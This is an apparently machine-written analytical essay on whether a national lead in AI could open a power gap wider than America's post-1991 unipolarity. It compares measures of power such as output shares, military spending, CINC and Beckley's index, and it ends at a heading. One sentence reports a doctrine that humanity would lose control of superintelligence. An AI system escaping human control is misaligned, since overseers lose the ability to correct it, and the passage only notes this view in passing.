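# Could a lead in AI create a power gap larger than any historical unipole?

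## What a unipole is and what a larger gap would mean

In international relations, a unipole is the single great power in a system where no other state can match its overall capability. The United States became one when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, with a wider lead than any power in the modern state system had held before. Some writers on artificial intelligence now expect an even wider lead. They argue that a state far enough ahead in AI could outproduce and outfight every other state, and perhaps destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons before they could use them. Others think nuclear deterrence would stop it well short of that. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also comes from using the word "lead" for several different quantities and from applying a theory of unipolar peace developed for a narrower case.

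### Poles, hegemons and empires

Political scientists say that states live in anarchy, meaning that no government stands above them to enforce their agreements or protect the weak. States may cooperate a good deal, but each has to watch what the others could do to it. Polarity is the number of great powers, or "poles", which are the states that matter most when others assess these threats. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) gives the conventional two-part test. A pole commands an especially large share of the resources that states use to get what they want, and it excels in every component of capability, including population, territory, economic strength, military strength and the competence of its institutions. Scholars largely agree that four or more states passed this test before 1945, two did by about 1950, and only one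 of those two still did by the 1990s.

A state that led the world in AI but lagged elsewhere would not meet the requirement to excel in everything unless its lead in AI spread into its economy, armed forces and administration.

Unipolarity describes only how power is distributed among states, while hegemony and empire describe political relationships. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro argues that a unipole would become a hegemon if it could control the external behaviour of all other states. An empire goes further and denies its subordinate peoples even legal equality. A mere unipole's preponderance is incomplete, so other states have considerable room to pursue their own policies. Monteiro argues that this incompleteness keeps the system anarchic.

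A unipole can therefore fail to get its way and remain a unipole. In *Assessing the Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2011) concede that Washington could not get much Chinese help over Iran or persuade North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, but they do not treat either failure as evidence against their claim that the world was unipolar. They add that much of a unipole's power lies in stopping others from doing what they otherwise would. This "blocking power" is easy to underrate and hard to measure because the wars and alliances it prevents never happen.

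States that fear a stronger one can balance against it, by arming or forming an alliance, or bandwagon by siding with it. Balance-of-power theory predicts that concentrated power will provoke balancing. In the 1990s many scholars expected new great powers to restore an equilibrium soon, but most of the major powers cut their defence spending.

### Wohlforth's threshold

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. In the core passage, which Monteiro quotes at length, he starts from the size of the American advantage. A state will compete to lead the international system only if it thinks it might win. After 1991 no other major power could adopt a policy whose success depended on beating the United States in a war or a long rivalry, and none had much reason to attract its hostility. Rivalry for leadership therefore stopped.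 The United States also had the means and the motive to calm quarrels among other states, which gained more from siding with it than from opposing it.

Wohlforth's later chapter, *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World* (2002), explains why opposing a unipole would be so difficult. Every state benefits from a balance of power whether or not it helped create it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Power is hard to project over long distances, so governments usually worry more about their neighbours than about a stronger state far away. Members of an alliance also give up some autonomy, and they lose more when they oppose a stronger state because the alliance must be tighter.

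Wohlforth's example is Europe in May 1811. Five coalitions against Napoleon had failed, and Russia, the only other empire that could have joined Britain in resisting, was collaborating with France. A sixth coalition won, but only after the campaigns in Spain and Russia showed that France was weaker than others had thought. Wohlforth suggests that French dominance might have lasted for decades if France had been somewhat stronger.

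From this he concludes that every system has a threshold of concentrated power at which forming a counter-coalition becomes prohibitively difficult. Beyond it, any further shift of power toward the leader "reinforces rather than undermines equilibrium". He gives no percentage because the threshold depends on geography. Two oceans separate the United States from the other great powers. Those powers are clustered in and around Eurasia, so any that arms itself alarms its neighbours first. The threshold should therefore be lower today than it was in Napoleon's Europe.

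At face value, the argument suggests that a state with a large AI lead would be secure, since a wider gap should be more stable. But the gap Wohlforth described left the other great powers independent, and Russia and China kept their own nuclear forces. The 2002 chapter deliberately sets aside nuclear weapons. To give the prediction of a counter-coalition its best chance, it treats the distribution of material resources as the only thing that has changed since the eighteenth century. That is a reasonable way to ask whether states would combine against the America of 2002, but it leaves open how they would treat a leader that was about to acquire the means to disarm them.

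A state balances against a leading power when it expects to lose less by resisting than by accommodating it. Wohlforth explains why states lose more by resisting as the leader grows stronger. In the case he studied, they lost little by accommodating, since a government that accommodated Washington accepted a good deal of American influence but kept its territory, its independence and any deterrent it had. If a leader were approaching the power to take those away, both losses would grow, and it is unclear from the threshold argument which would grow faster. Some rivals might then consider preventive war.

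Monteiro says his theory no longer applies once the unipole controls every other state. Below that point, he divides the other states into major powers, which can deter the unipole, and minor powers, which cannot. His examples of major powers are the nuclear-armed states, including North Korea as well as China, and he counts Japan as a minor power despite its wealth. An AI system that cancelled nuclear deterrence would therefore turn Russia and China into minor powers, even if no country's economic output changed. Monteiro expects a unipole's wars to be against minor powers.

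The label "unipolar" is of little help in tracking such a change, because once a state qualifies, the label stays the same however much further ahead it moves. For the question of AI, the size and kind of the gap matter more than the name of the system. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves came to call the concept "totally inadequate" for assessing how the American position has changed since 1991. In their newer scheme, the United States remains the only state with the capability to be a superpower, while China has a separate category to itself. A critic, in a reply published by the Cato Institute, argues that the system is no longer unipolar because balancing against the United States exists, whatever its intensity.

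### AI and the idea of a decisive advantage

Transformative AI is AI that changes economic and military capability at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger term, "superintelligence", for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in all domains, or even humanity's combined intelligence. At the end of 2026, nobody has built superintelligence. The best publicly available systems, most of them American, can complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and they do a growing share of their developers' research. Several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls "powerful AI".

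Such systems could affect national power in several ways. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, distinguishes effects on deterrence and the use of force, on the resources behind national power, and on a state's ability to understand its surroundings and adapt. The boldest forecasts combine these effects into a sequence. AI takes over the work of improving AI, so a small early lead compounds. The leader applies the resulting systems to weapons, missile defence, cyber-attack and factory production. Eventually it can neutralise every rival with little loss to itself and shut down their AI programmes for good.

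Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine and describe two competing views. One holds that humanity would lose control of superintelligence, so no state would enjoy the advantage. The other expects AI to automate a lot of work without producing weapons that let one actor prevail over all others.

The end point of the sequence is called a decisive strategic advantage, a term that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. People who discuss the idea now commonly define it as a position of superiority sufficient for complete world domination. It could lead to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

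Patell and Guest use a definition that is easier to apply, taken from forthcoming work by a researcher named Coates. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it can secure its preferred outcomes by every lever of power and can keep that position indefinitely. A state with an unbeatable army fails the first condition if a rival could still destroy its cities in return, and a state with a ten-year lead fails the second if others will eventually catch up. To meet the first condition, Patell and Guest write, the leader would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to below the level of unacceptable disaster. Coates thinks sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to achieve this. Patell and Guest leave the question open, but point out that rivals might act on the fear of such an advantage whether or not it is technically possible.

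### Three readings of a larger gap

People who say that AI will widen the gap may mean that the leader will hold a larger *share* of the world's resources, or that the *ratio* between the leader and the second state will grow. In the literature on decisive advantage, a wider gap usually means greater *freedom of action*, where the leader can do more without anyone being able to stop it, up to disarming every rival.

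The leader's share of world resources matters most for coalitions. If the leader holds a fraction *s*, all other states together hold (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much as it does. At a quarter of the world total, roughly the American share of output in 2006, the rest combined have three times the leader's resources. At one half they are level, and above that no coalition could match the leader's resources, even if every other state joined. The ratio of the leader's resources to the second state's matters for a single challenger, but a ratio of *r* only limits the leader's share to at most *r*/(*r* + 1). A leader twice as strong as the second state holds at most two thirds of the total, and may hold much less if there are many mid-sized states.

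Freedom of action is harder to measure. Brooks and Wohlforth write that the United States had a wider "menu of choice" after 1991, meaning it could plan a military operation without considering how a rival superpower would respond. But that freedom had limits. Monteiro observes in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that other nuclear powers might avoid defeat in a defensive war against the United States, even though none could compete with it globally. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment called nuclear deterrence a key check on what even technologically very powerful states can impose.

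The leader's freedom doesn't always come at other states' expense, either. *Unipolar Politics as Usual* (Voeten 2011), a reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, argues that the end of the Soviet threat loosened the constraints on America's allies too. In the early 1980s the German chancellor Helmut Kohl accepted American missiles against the wishes of most of his voters. In 2002 his successor, Gerhard Schröder, could oppose the Iraq war without having to worry about a superpower contest. A leader may also choose not to use its freedom. Kupchan, writing in the same volume as Wohlforth in 2002, expected the American public to tire of the burden while the country was still far ahead.

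An invented example shows how far the readings can diverge. In this world, the leader has 30 per cent of output, the second state has 20 per cent, and three rivals could retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The table gives three ways that world might change.

| | Leader's share | Second state's share | All others | Ratio of leader to second | Rivals able to retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
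| Starting point | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Two AI powers outgrow the rest | 40% | 32% | 28% | 1.25 | 3 |
| The second state breaks up | 28% | 7% | 65% | 4 | 4 |
| The leader can disarm its rivals | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |

Each change in the table produces the widest gap by only one measure. When two AI powers outgrow the rest, the leader's share rises by a third, but its nearest rival draws closer. When the second state breaks up, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 4, but the leader's share slips, and because two of the fragments inherit nuclear weapons, the leader faces one more state that can hurt it. In the bottom row, no economic statistic changes, but the leader has more freedom of action than in any other row.

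No state has yet held this kind of lead, so the evidence is indirect, and most of it bears on one reading better than on the others. Statistics of national power measure past and present shares and ratios, and growth models project them forward on stated assumptions. Measurements of today's AI lead provide a starting point, but they count chips and compare models, and cannot by themselves show what a government could do with either. Earlier cases of predominance can show whether comparable shares have existed before and how long they lasted, but no rival had nuclear weapons in those cases.

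Evidence on freedom of action comes from the 1991 Gulf War, which shows what a technology gap did to one large army without a nuclear deterrent behind it, and from data on wars that the stronger side lost, which show how often greater resources failed to produce the result it wanted. The intelligence record gives an idea of how useful it was to know a rival's plans. The most direct evidence on whether a state could disarm every rival is technical analysis of whether submarines, mobile missiles and their command systems could survive an attack, and that analysis has to account for sensors and weapons that nobody has built. Bargaining models and exercises can test whether a state's approach to such a position would tempt rivals to fight, given assumptions about what they know and fear. Studies of legitimacy examine whether other states would comply without being forced, which would remain an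 open question even after a successful disarming strike.

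## How far ahead the United States was after 1991

The American lead after 1991 was much wider in military power than in economic output. In 2006 the United States produced about three times as much as Japan, the second-largest economy, but spent nine times as much on its armed forces as Britain, the second-largest military spender. Its advantage in military research was probably larger still.

Many of the published figures come from Brooks and Wohlforth, whose tables cover 2006 and 2014. Because the tables give figures for single years, a measure's true peak may be higher than the highest figure shown.

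### Shares of world output

The size of the economic lead depends on how one converts other countries' output into dollars. Unlike market exchange rates, purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for local prices, which raises the figures for poorer countries, where labour and services are cheap. *Command of the Commons* (Posen 2003) gives both. At market rates, the United States had 29.5 per cent of world output in 1999, Japan 14 per cent and China 3.4 per cent. On the PPP figures that the CIA published in 2001, the United States had 23 per cent, China 10 per cent and Japan 7 per cent. On both measures, the United States had a little over twice the output of the second-largest economy, which was Japan at market rates and China at PPP.

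By 2006 the American share of world GDP at market exchange rates had fallen to 27.5 per cent, according to International Monetary Fund data tabulated in *World Out of Balance* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2008). Yet the American economy had gone from about twice the size of the second-largest to three times, because Japan's share had dropped to 9.1 per cent. By 2014 the American share was 22.5 per cent and China, now second, had 13.4 per cent, so the American economy was 1.7 times the size of the next. In eight years the Chinese economy had grown from a fifth of the size of the American one to three fifths.

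Purchasing power parity (PPP) makes the American lead look smaller and shorter. A World Bank PPP estimate put China's economy in 2006 at about 40 per cent of the American one, double its size at market exchange rates. Nye (2020) writes that China overtook the United States in 2014 by PPP but was still only about two thirds as large at market rates. He considers PPP sound for comparing welfare but poor for comparing power, since countries pay market rates for imported oil and jet engines. As a historical example of this problem, Brooks and Wohlforth note that PPP estimates make India's economy in the mid-nineteenth century much larger than Britain's.

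But market rates understate what China's military spending buys, because the government pays its soldiers and domestic arms factories in local prices, which are lower than those in the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that nobody knows how much to discount the PPP figures when comparing national power. Market rates are probably the better guide for a state that has to import its most advanced components, but they become less reliable as it learns to make them at home.

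In their 2015/16 article, Brooks and Wohlforth argue that output overstates China's position, whatever prices are used to measure it. For example, output leaves out environmental damage, and a study by the World Bank and China's environmental agency put the cost of air and water pollution alone at 5.8 per cent of Chinese output. They prefer "inclusive wealth", a United Nations measure that adds up a country's manufactured capital, natural resources and human capital (the skills, education and health of its people). By that measure the United States had almost $144 trillion in 2010, 4.5 times as much as China. But about three quarters of the difference is human capital, which better indicates what a country could build over a generation than what its government can spend this decade.

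### Military spending and research

The United States' share of military spending by the major powers rose from 47 per cent in 1991 to 66 per cent by 2006, according to Brooks and Wohlforth's calculations from Stockholm International Peace Research Institute data. Most of the other powers spent a shrinking share of GDP on their militaries in the late 1990s, and the United States raised its spending after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), Brooks and Wohlforth expected the United States to spend more on its military in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 states combined.

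This lead was cheap by American standards. The United States spent about 4 per cent of national output on its armed forces in 2006, compared with an average of 7.5 per cent during the Cold War. At the Cold War rate, its 2006 military budget would have been nearly $1 trillion, or about 17 times Britain's. The United States could therefore have opened a wider gap than the one scholars measured.

The American lead in military spending also shrank quickly. In 2006 the United States spent 8.9 times as much as the second-largest spender. In 2014 it spent $610 billion and China spent an estimated $216 billion, a ratio of 2.8. Over those eight years, the American share of world military spending fell from 46 per cent to 34 per cent, and its share among the seven major powers in the 2006 table fell from 66 per cent to 54 per cent.

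Military research is harder to compare because reliable Chinese and Russian figures are lacking. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry 2001) puts the American share of the world's military research and development at 80 per cent, and refers readers to Wohlforth's 1999 article for this and other indicators. The 2008 book's estimate for 1998 is more cautious, at "over half" of the world total and more than 75 per cent of the major powers' total. In 2004 the United States spent $75.5 billion, seven times as much as Britain, France, Germany and Japan combined. A rough estimate puts Chinese spending some years later at about $6 billion a year, which would make China the second-largest spender, with the United States spending about 13 times as much.

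The American lead in civilian technology was smaller than the military lead. In the mid-2000s the United States spent about 2.6 times as much as Japan on research of all kinds, and by 2011 it spent about twice as much as China. One common measure of invention is the number of inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, and in 2005 Japan had 15,239 of these to the United States' 16,368. So the military gap came from the US government's funding choices over several decades as well as from the general level of American technology.

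### Command of the commons

Posen used the term "command of the commons" to describe what American military spending had achieved, which was military dominance of the sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet. The sea and space belong to no state, and few states can keep American warplanes out of their high airspace. Other states still use these areas in peacetime, but command means that the United States gets far more military use out of them, can credibly threaten to deny them to others, and would defeat a challenger so badly that it could not try again for a very long time.

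Around 2002 the US Navy had 54 nuclear attack submarines, which Posen considers perhaps the key to controlling the open ocean. Russia had between 20 and 30, and Britain, France and China were the only other countries that could build them. The US Navy had 12 aircraft carriers, nine of them nuclear-powered, and France had the only other nuclear-powered carrier. The US Navy also operated a dozen large ships that carried helicopters and short-take-off jets for the Marine Corps. Britain had three comparable ships, each little more than half the size.

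Monteiro adds that the American fleet was larger than the world's other 17 ocean-going war fleets combined. At the end of the nineteenth century, Britain had aimed only to match the next two. He also counts more than 1,000 facilities in over 140 countries that American forces maintained or could use. These facilities matter as much as the ships because aircraft and troops need somewhere to refuel and resupply on the way to a distant war.

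In their 2015/16 article, Brooks and Wohlforth compared six powers on Posen's indicators, including satellites, drones, modern combat aircraft, tankers and transport ships. They concluded that the military gap was still wider than in any earlier period of modern history except the decade or so after 1991. Satellites let American commanders find and identify large targets almost anywhere. But the claim is weakest for space, because the United States is less able to keep other armed forces out of space than out of the sea or air, and both Russia and China have anti-satellite weapons.

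Posen thought American command of the commons stopped at "contested zones", where adversaries could still fight American forces with some hope of success. He did not expect the United States to dominate these zones soon. By 2015 China's accurate missiles had made its coastal waters much more dangerous for American aircraft and surface ships, though not for submarines. Brooks and Wohlforth expected that neither side would be able to safely use ships or aircraft to project power there. The United States had therefore lost some freedom of action in the region that mattered most to its main rival, though it remained far ahead in the global counts.

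### Turning wealth into modern forces

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that a rival could not quickly close the military gap with the United States by matching its yearly budget, because armed forces build up over decades. They are responding to critics, including Posen, who object to using budgets as a measure of power because a rich rival might catch up simply by choosing to spend more. Between 2000 and 2014 the United States spent $8.7 trillion on defence and China $1.5 trillion, at constant prices. Much of that money went on wages and operations, but if China had matched the American budget in 2015, it would still have started a long way behind.

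Brooks and Wohlforth also argue that countries now take longer to turn money into advanced forces. In the 1930s, Germany took only a few years to go from near disarmament to being able to conquer most of Europe. Military aircraft took about five years to develop in the 1960s and about ten in the 1990s. By the time they wrote, a new combat aircraft took 15 to 20 years and a military satellite about 20. Britain expected to need up to 17 years to replace its missile submarines, despite its long experience and substantial American help.

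To contest the commons, a state would need a very large scientific and industrial base, not just a few weapons it had bought or copied. It would also need engineers who had learned to manage projects with thousands of suppliers, and officers who could use the resulting ships, aircraft, satellites and communications together, which takes years of training and a willingness to delegate decisions. Brooks and Wohlforth found China well behind in all of these areas. Its nuclear attack submarines were roughly comparable to American ones of the 1950s. It had put great effort into jet engines but could not mass-produce good ones, so its carrier-based fighter had to take off with either a partial fuel load or very few missiles. China had advanced fastest in fields such as missiles, where there was less to learn.

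Technology held back earlier challengers less. Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union were close enough to the leading state's technological level that their strength depended largely on the size of their economies and their willingness to spend on arms. Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that China had, or would soon have, a large enough economy to seek a superpower's forces, but that it lacked the technology and would for decades.

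Their argument is the best reason to think that the post-1991 military lead would be harder to overcome than earlier ones. But the argument depends on how long people take to design, test and manufacture complicated weapons, and AI might change that. If AI sped up this work for every state, the forces the United States had accumulated would protect it less. If only one state could use AI this way, it could build new forces faster than its rivals could respond. The evidence from 2015 doesn't show which is more likely, and its description of Chinese industry is more than a decade old.

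### Disputes over the size and length of the lead

The political scientist Christopher Layne has been predicting an early end to unipolarity since 1993. In 2004 he suggested that historians might come to see the Iraq War as the beginning of serious balancing against the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the other powers did not balance. By 2006 no coalition had formed, and the other major powers' combined share of military spending had fallen. China was spending about 2 per cent of its output on defence, half the American rate, although a state with a smaller economy would have to spend a larger share than the leader to catch up. Some scholars do count China's military modernisation as balancing, but Brooks and Wohlforth object that any state with military equipment as old as China's would want to replace it.

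The 2014 figures give more support to Layne's view of how long the lead would last. China was still spending only 2.1 per cent of its output on defence, so by this test it was not balancing any harder. But its economy had grown so much that the American defence budget was less than three times China's, down from nearly 11 times. A lead can therefore be temporary even when it is too large for rivals to balance against.

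*The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2023) places the United States "safely above China and far, far above every other country". Joshua Shifrinson disputes the size of this lead in his reply, *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), published by the Cato Institute. He agrees that the United States is still the most powerful state, but thinks Brooks and Wohlforth's own indicators point to the end of unipolarity. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and now makes many of the chips the world economy runs on. Shifrinson argues that because China produces a lot of good, if not great, equipment, America's technological lead might not be decisive in a war between the two countries.

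Brooks and Wohlforth partly answer this in their 2015/16 article. They point out that half of China's exports were goods assembled from imported parts, and that foreign companies controlled 84 per cent of this trade in 2010. The United States earned $105 billion a year from royalties and licence fees, while China earned less than $1 billion. Factory output was therefore a poor guide to what Chinese firms could design. This is less convincing against Shifrinson's point about war. In a conflict near its own coast, China would only need weapons good enough to keep American forces away, and Brooks and Wohlforth accept that its missiles had already begun to do so.

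### The margin an AI lead would have to exceed

The table shows the widest American margin in these sources for each measure, with a later figure where there is one. The United States had previously held a larger lead only in output, just after 1945, when the war had temporarily depressed every other major economy.

| Measure | Widest reported margin after 1991 | Later figure | Source of the widest margin |
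|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world output, market rates | 29.5% (1999) | 22.5% (2014) | Posen |
| Share of world output, PPP | 23% (published 2001) | Smaller than China's from 2014 | Posen |
| Output relative to the second state, market rates | 3.0 times Japan's (2006) | About 1.5 times China's (2020) | Brooks and Wohlforth |
| Share of world military spending | 46% (2006) | 34% (2014) | Brooks and Wohlforth |
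| Military spending relative to the second state | 8.9 times Britain's (2006) | 2.8 times China's (2014) | Brooks and Wohlforth |
| Share of world military research | 80%, or "over half" on a more cautious count (late 1990s) | – | Ikenberry; Brooks and Wohlforth |
| Military research relative to the second state | About 13 times China's (rough estimate, early 2010s) | – | Brooks and Wohlforth |
| Nuclear attack submarines | 54, against Russia's 20–30 (about 2002) | – | Posen |
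| Nuclear-powered aircraft carriers | 9, against France's 1 (about 2002) | – | Posen |

The American lead never included a demonstrated ability to destroy all of Russia's nuclear weapons before Russia could fire them. In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth credited the United States with "overwhelming nuclear superiority", and some analysts later argued that Russia's decline was weakening deterrence. But having more and better nuclear weapons does not by itself give a country that ability. Like Monteiro, Brooks and Wohlforth accepted that nuclear-armed states could still resist American forces near their own territory.

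The United States also could not govern other countries at will. In 1999 the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed a stricter definition of unipolarity, under which the leading state could settle important international issues alone and no combination of other states could stop it. He concluded that the United States did not qualify. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, many observers lowered their estimates of American power even though the country's material lead had hardly changed. Nye observes that, with its technology, the United States could dominate the air, sea and space far more easily than it could control the politics of a foreign city in revolt.

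## Why standard power indices would misread an AI advantage

The size of the American lead depends on whether it is measured by economic output, military budgets or ship counts. Researchers who study hundreds of wars and disputes need one figure for every state in every year, so they combine several resources into an index. If one state gained a large lead in AI, the index they use most would hardly change, and the best-known alternative might overstate that state's power.

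### How CINC works

The political scientist J. David Singer devised the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) in the 1960s. The scores now come from Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the latest release from a research project that compiles statistics on conflicts from 1816 onwards. A state's score is the average of its shares of six world totals in a given year:

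CINC = (*TP* + *UP* + *IS* + *EC* + *ME* + *MP*) / 6

*TP* is the state's share of the world's population, *UP* its share of urban population, *IS* of iron and steel production, *EC* of primary energy consumption, *ME* of military spending and *MP* of military personnel. A state with a quarter of each would score 0.25, or 25 points out of 100. The United States had the highest score on record in 1945, according to the *cow_nmc* manual page for peacesciencer, software that loads the data.

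The project's codebook, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), explains why it uses these six indicators. The project wanted indicators that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as they do today, which left few to choose from. It also assumed that equal amounts contribute equally, so a soldier counts the same in any army. It left out political institutions and the competence of citizens and officials, reasoning that these affect how efficiently a state uses its capabilities but are not capabilities themselves. Much of what AI could do for a state, such as planning a campaign that gets more out of the same soldiers and steel, would be excluded for the same reason.

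The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) was not designed to be the best predictor of success in war, and its compilers mention mounting evidence that material capabilities and success differ in important ways. Scholars who use CINC as a general measure of power go beyond what its compilers claimed for it.

### What the index got wrong

In 2007 China scored 19.9 points and the United States 14.2. India came third with 7.3, well ahead of Japan and Russia. Yet the United States was far ahead of China in output and military spending. China scored higher because four of the six components (population, urban population, steel and soldiers) are higher for states with many people or a lot of heavy industry. Military spending is the only component that clearly showed the American lead, and it counts for a sixth of the score.

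A broader measure than CINC shows China overtaking the United States much later. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) projected the two countries' capabilities under 29 scenarios. China passed the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s. CINC put China well ahead more than thirty years earlier.

The index also failed in the early 1980s, when it ranked the Soviet Union above the United States, partly because the Soviet Union made more steel than any other country and kept a larger army. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the capability indices of the time ignored two changes that were undermining Soviet power: weapons had come to depend on more complex technology, and production had spread across borders in ways that shut the Soviet economy out. By the 1980s Moscow could no longer meet a challenge by adding raw industrial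 inputs, as it had in the middle of the century, but those inputs still raised its score.

Brooks and Wohlforth therefore object generally to measures that span centuries, because these assume that everything else stays equal while the sources of national power keep changing. They prefer indicators fitted to the period, such as the satellites and nuclear submarines that gave the United States command of the commons. That is sound advice for comparing the United States with China in 2015, but it is less help in deciding whether an AI lead would exceed every earlier lead in power, because Victorian Britain had no satellites or nuclear submarines. A long-run comparison needs a common measure, and any measure that works for 1816 will probably leave out newer sources of power.

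### Adding AI to the formula

Suppose AI gives the leading state the equivalent of ten times its present skilled workforce. The new workers are programs, so population does not change, and at first neither do steel output, military spending or the number of soldiers. Only energy consumption rises, because the programs run in data centres. If the data centres raise the leader's share of world energy consumption by two percentage points, its CINC score, which is the average of six such shares, rises by a third of a percentage point.

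That would raise the 2007 American score from 14.2 to 14.5. The leader would gain exactly as much by using the same energy to smelt aluminium. To match China's 2007 score through energy alone, the United States would have needed another 34 percentage points of the world's energy consumption, assuming none of it came out of China's share.

A typing error once had a much larger effect. An early release of the data listed Russia as having 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million. When Correlates of War corrected that entry, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

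AI could even lower the leader's score. If the leader replaced half its troops with autonomous weapons, and its share of the world's military personnel fell from 6 per cent to 3 per cent, it would lose half a point. The gain from energy would offset part of that loss, but the score would still be a sixth of a point lower than before, even if the new force could easily beat the old one.

In practice, a state with ten times the skilled labour would probably grow richer, and its government could spend some of the money on arms. Raising its share of world military spending by ten percentage points would add 1.7 points to its CINC score. But CINC would reflect the advantage only after the government had increased its military budget, and some advantages might never lead to such a large increase. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. If that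 exposed a rival's missile submarines, the military balance could change enormously without changing any of the six shares that make up the leader's score.

### Beckley's measure

Michael Beckley (2018) argues in *The Power of Nations* that CINC and similar measures count gross resources without subtracting what a state must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. A large, poor population produces a lot but consumes most of it. Nineteenth-century China, one of his cases, had an enormous economy and army but still lost its wars with Britain. To roughly estimate net resources, he multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person, which he uses as a measure of how efficiently the country uses what it has.

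Beckley tested this measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years, and it predicted the outcomes more accurately than gross indicators did. He also substituted it for the usual measures in recently published studies, and it improved the statistical model's fit in most of them. The second test is weaker than it sounds because he measured the fit on the same cases used to estimate the model.

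The measure multiplies GDP by GDP per person, so it equals GDP squared divided by population. Squaring GDP spreads countries much further apart and magnifies any uncertainty about GDP, as the comparison of the United States and China shows. China had a little over four times as many people as the United States, and the table uses both market-rate and PPP figures for China's economy.

| Measure | United States relative to China |
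|---|---|
| CINC (2007) | 0.7 |
| GDP, PPP (2006) | 2.5 |
| GDP, market rates (2006) | 5 |
| Military spending (2006) | Nearly 11 |
| GDP × GDP per person, PPP (2006) | About 27 |
| GDP × GDP per person, market rates (2006) | About 110 |

Taken literally, Beckley's measure implies that the United States was 110 times as strong as China, a ratio too implausible to use in planning a war. The measure is better read as a ranking, which cannot show how much wider one power gap is than another.

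If AI doubles a country's output while its population stays the same, the measure quadruples. If output rises tenfold, the measure rises a hundredfold. *The Balance of Power and War* describes another net measure that reacts much less, "surplus domestic product", which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020. It is a country's GDP minus the minimum needed to keep its people alive. If a country with an output of $80,000 per person and a subsistence cost of $1,000 doubles its output, its surplus also roughly doubles, from $79,000 to $159,000 per person. The same AI boom would therefore multiply national power by four on one net measure and by about two on the other, and would leave CINC unchanged until the government spent some of the money.

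Beckley's choice makes historical sense, because countries with high output per person have usually had the engineers, firms and officials needed to build and run complicated armed forces. But AI could raise output per person without improving any of these, for instance if most of the gain came from consumer software and entertainment. Some small oil exporters are already very rich per head but depend on others for their defence. So in the first years of an AI boom, the measure would probably overstate what the leader could do with its wealth.

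On the other hand, an AI workforce needs chips and electricity but no food, housing or pensions, so much of its output would be surplus in Beckley's sense. His measure could also understate an AI advantage. If AI made skilled work very cheap, the market value of that work might rise far less than the amount done. And a secret government model used to plan operations or find flaws in a rival's computer networks would add almost nothing to GDP.

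### Learning power from past disputes

Researchers can derive a formula from the record of past conflicts instead of choosing one in advance. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) did this for militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. It began with the standard measure of relative military power, the capability ratio, which is one side's CINC score divided by the sum of both. The ratio would be 0.42 for the United States against China in 2007. The paper found that the ratio was "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how disputes ended.

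They then used machine learning to build a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same data. Its improvement over guessing was an order of magnitude larger. The raw statistics on soldiers, steel and energy therefore do contain information about who prevails, but much of it is lost when researchers average the six shares and take a ratio. Because the original improvement over guessing was very small, the DOE score may still leave most outcomes unexplained.

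Carroll and Kenkel also replaced the standard measure with DOE scores in 18 published analyses of pairs of states. The scores usually improved the fit, including on cases not used to estimate the models, which is a harder test than the one Beckley's replications used. In a further replication, the new measure overturned the original finding, suggesting instead that conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing arrangement has a preponderance of power. A poor measure of power can therefore lead scholars to the wrong conclusion about when states fight, and any statistical claim that large gaps keep the peace depends partly on how its author measured the gap.

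Adding AI to such a model and retraining it on past disputes would not show how much weight AI should have. Suppose a state's chance of winning depends on a weighted sum of its resources, including a term *w* × *A*, where *A* is its AI capability. In nearly every dispute since 1816, *A* was zero for both sides, so the term was zero whatever the value of *w*. A model in which AI decides the outcome therefore fits the record as well as one in which AI has no effect.

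The weights on older resources such as steel and soldiers would also become unreliable. For much of the period, countries that made a lot of steel also tended to have advanced industry, so steel output was a rough proxy for technology. That link broke in the Soviet Union, which made a lot of steel but lagged in technology, so a model that relied on steel would overrate it. A model fitted to past armies, in which more soldiers meant more strength, would also underrate a state that had replaced its soldiers with machines.

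An extreme lead would also lie outside the range of the data. Models based on decision trees, a common machine-learning method, give every case beyond that range the same prediction as the most extreme cases inside it. Other methods extend a curve into a range where there are no observations to support it. A government that expects to lose badly may also give way before any dispute begins, so the data are least likely to include the confrontations that would be most informative about overwhelming superiority.

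### What an AI-aware measure would need

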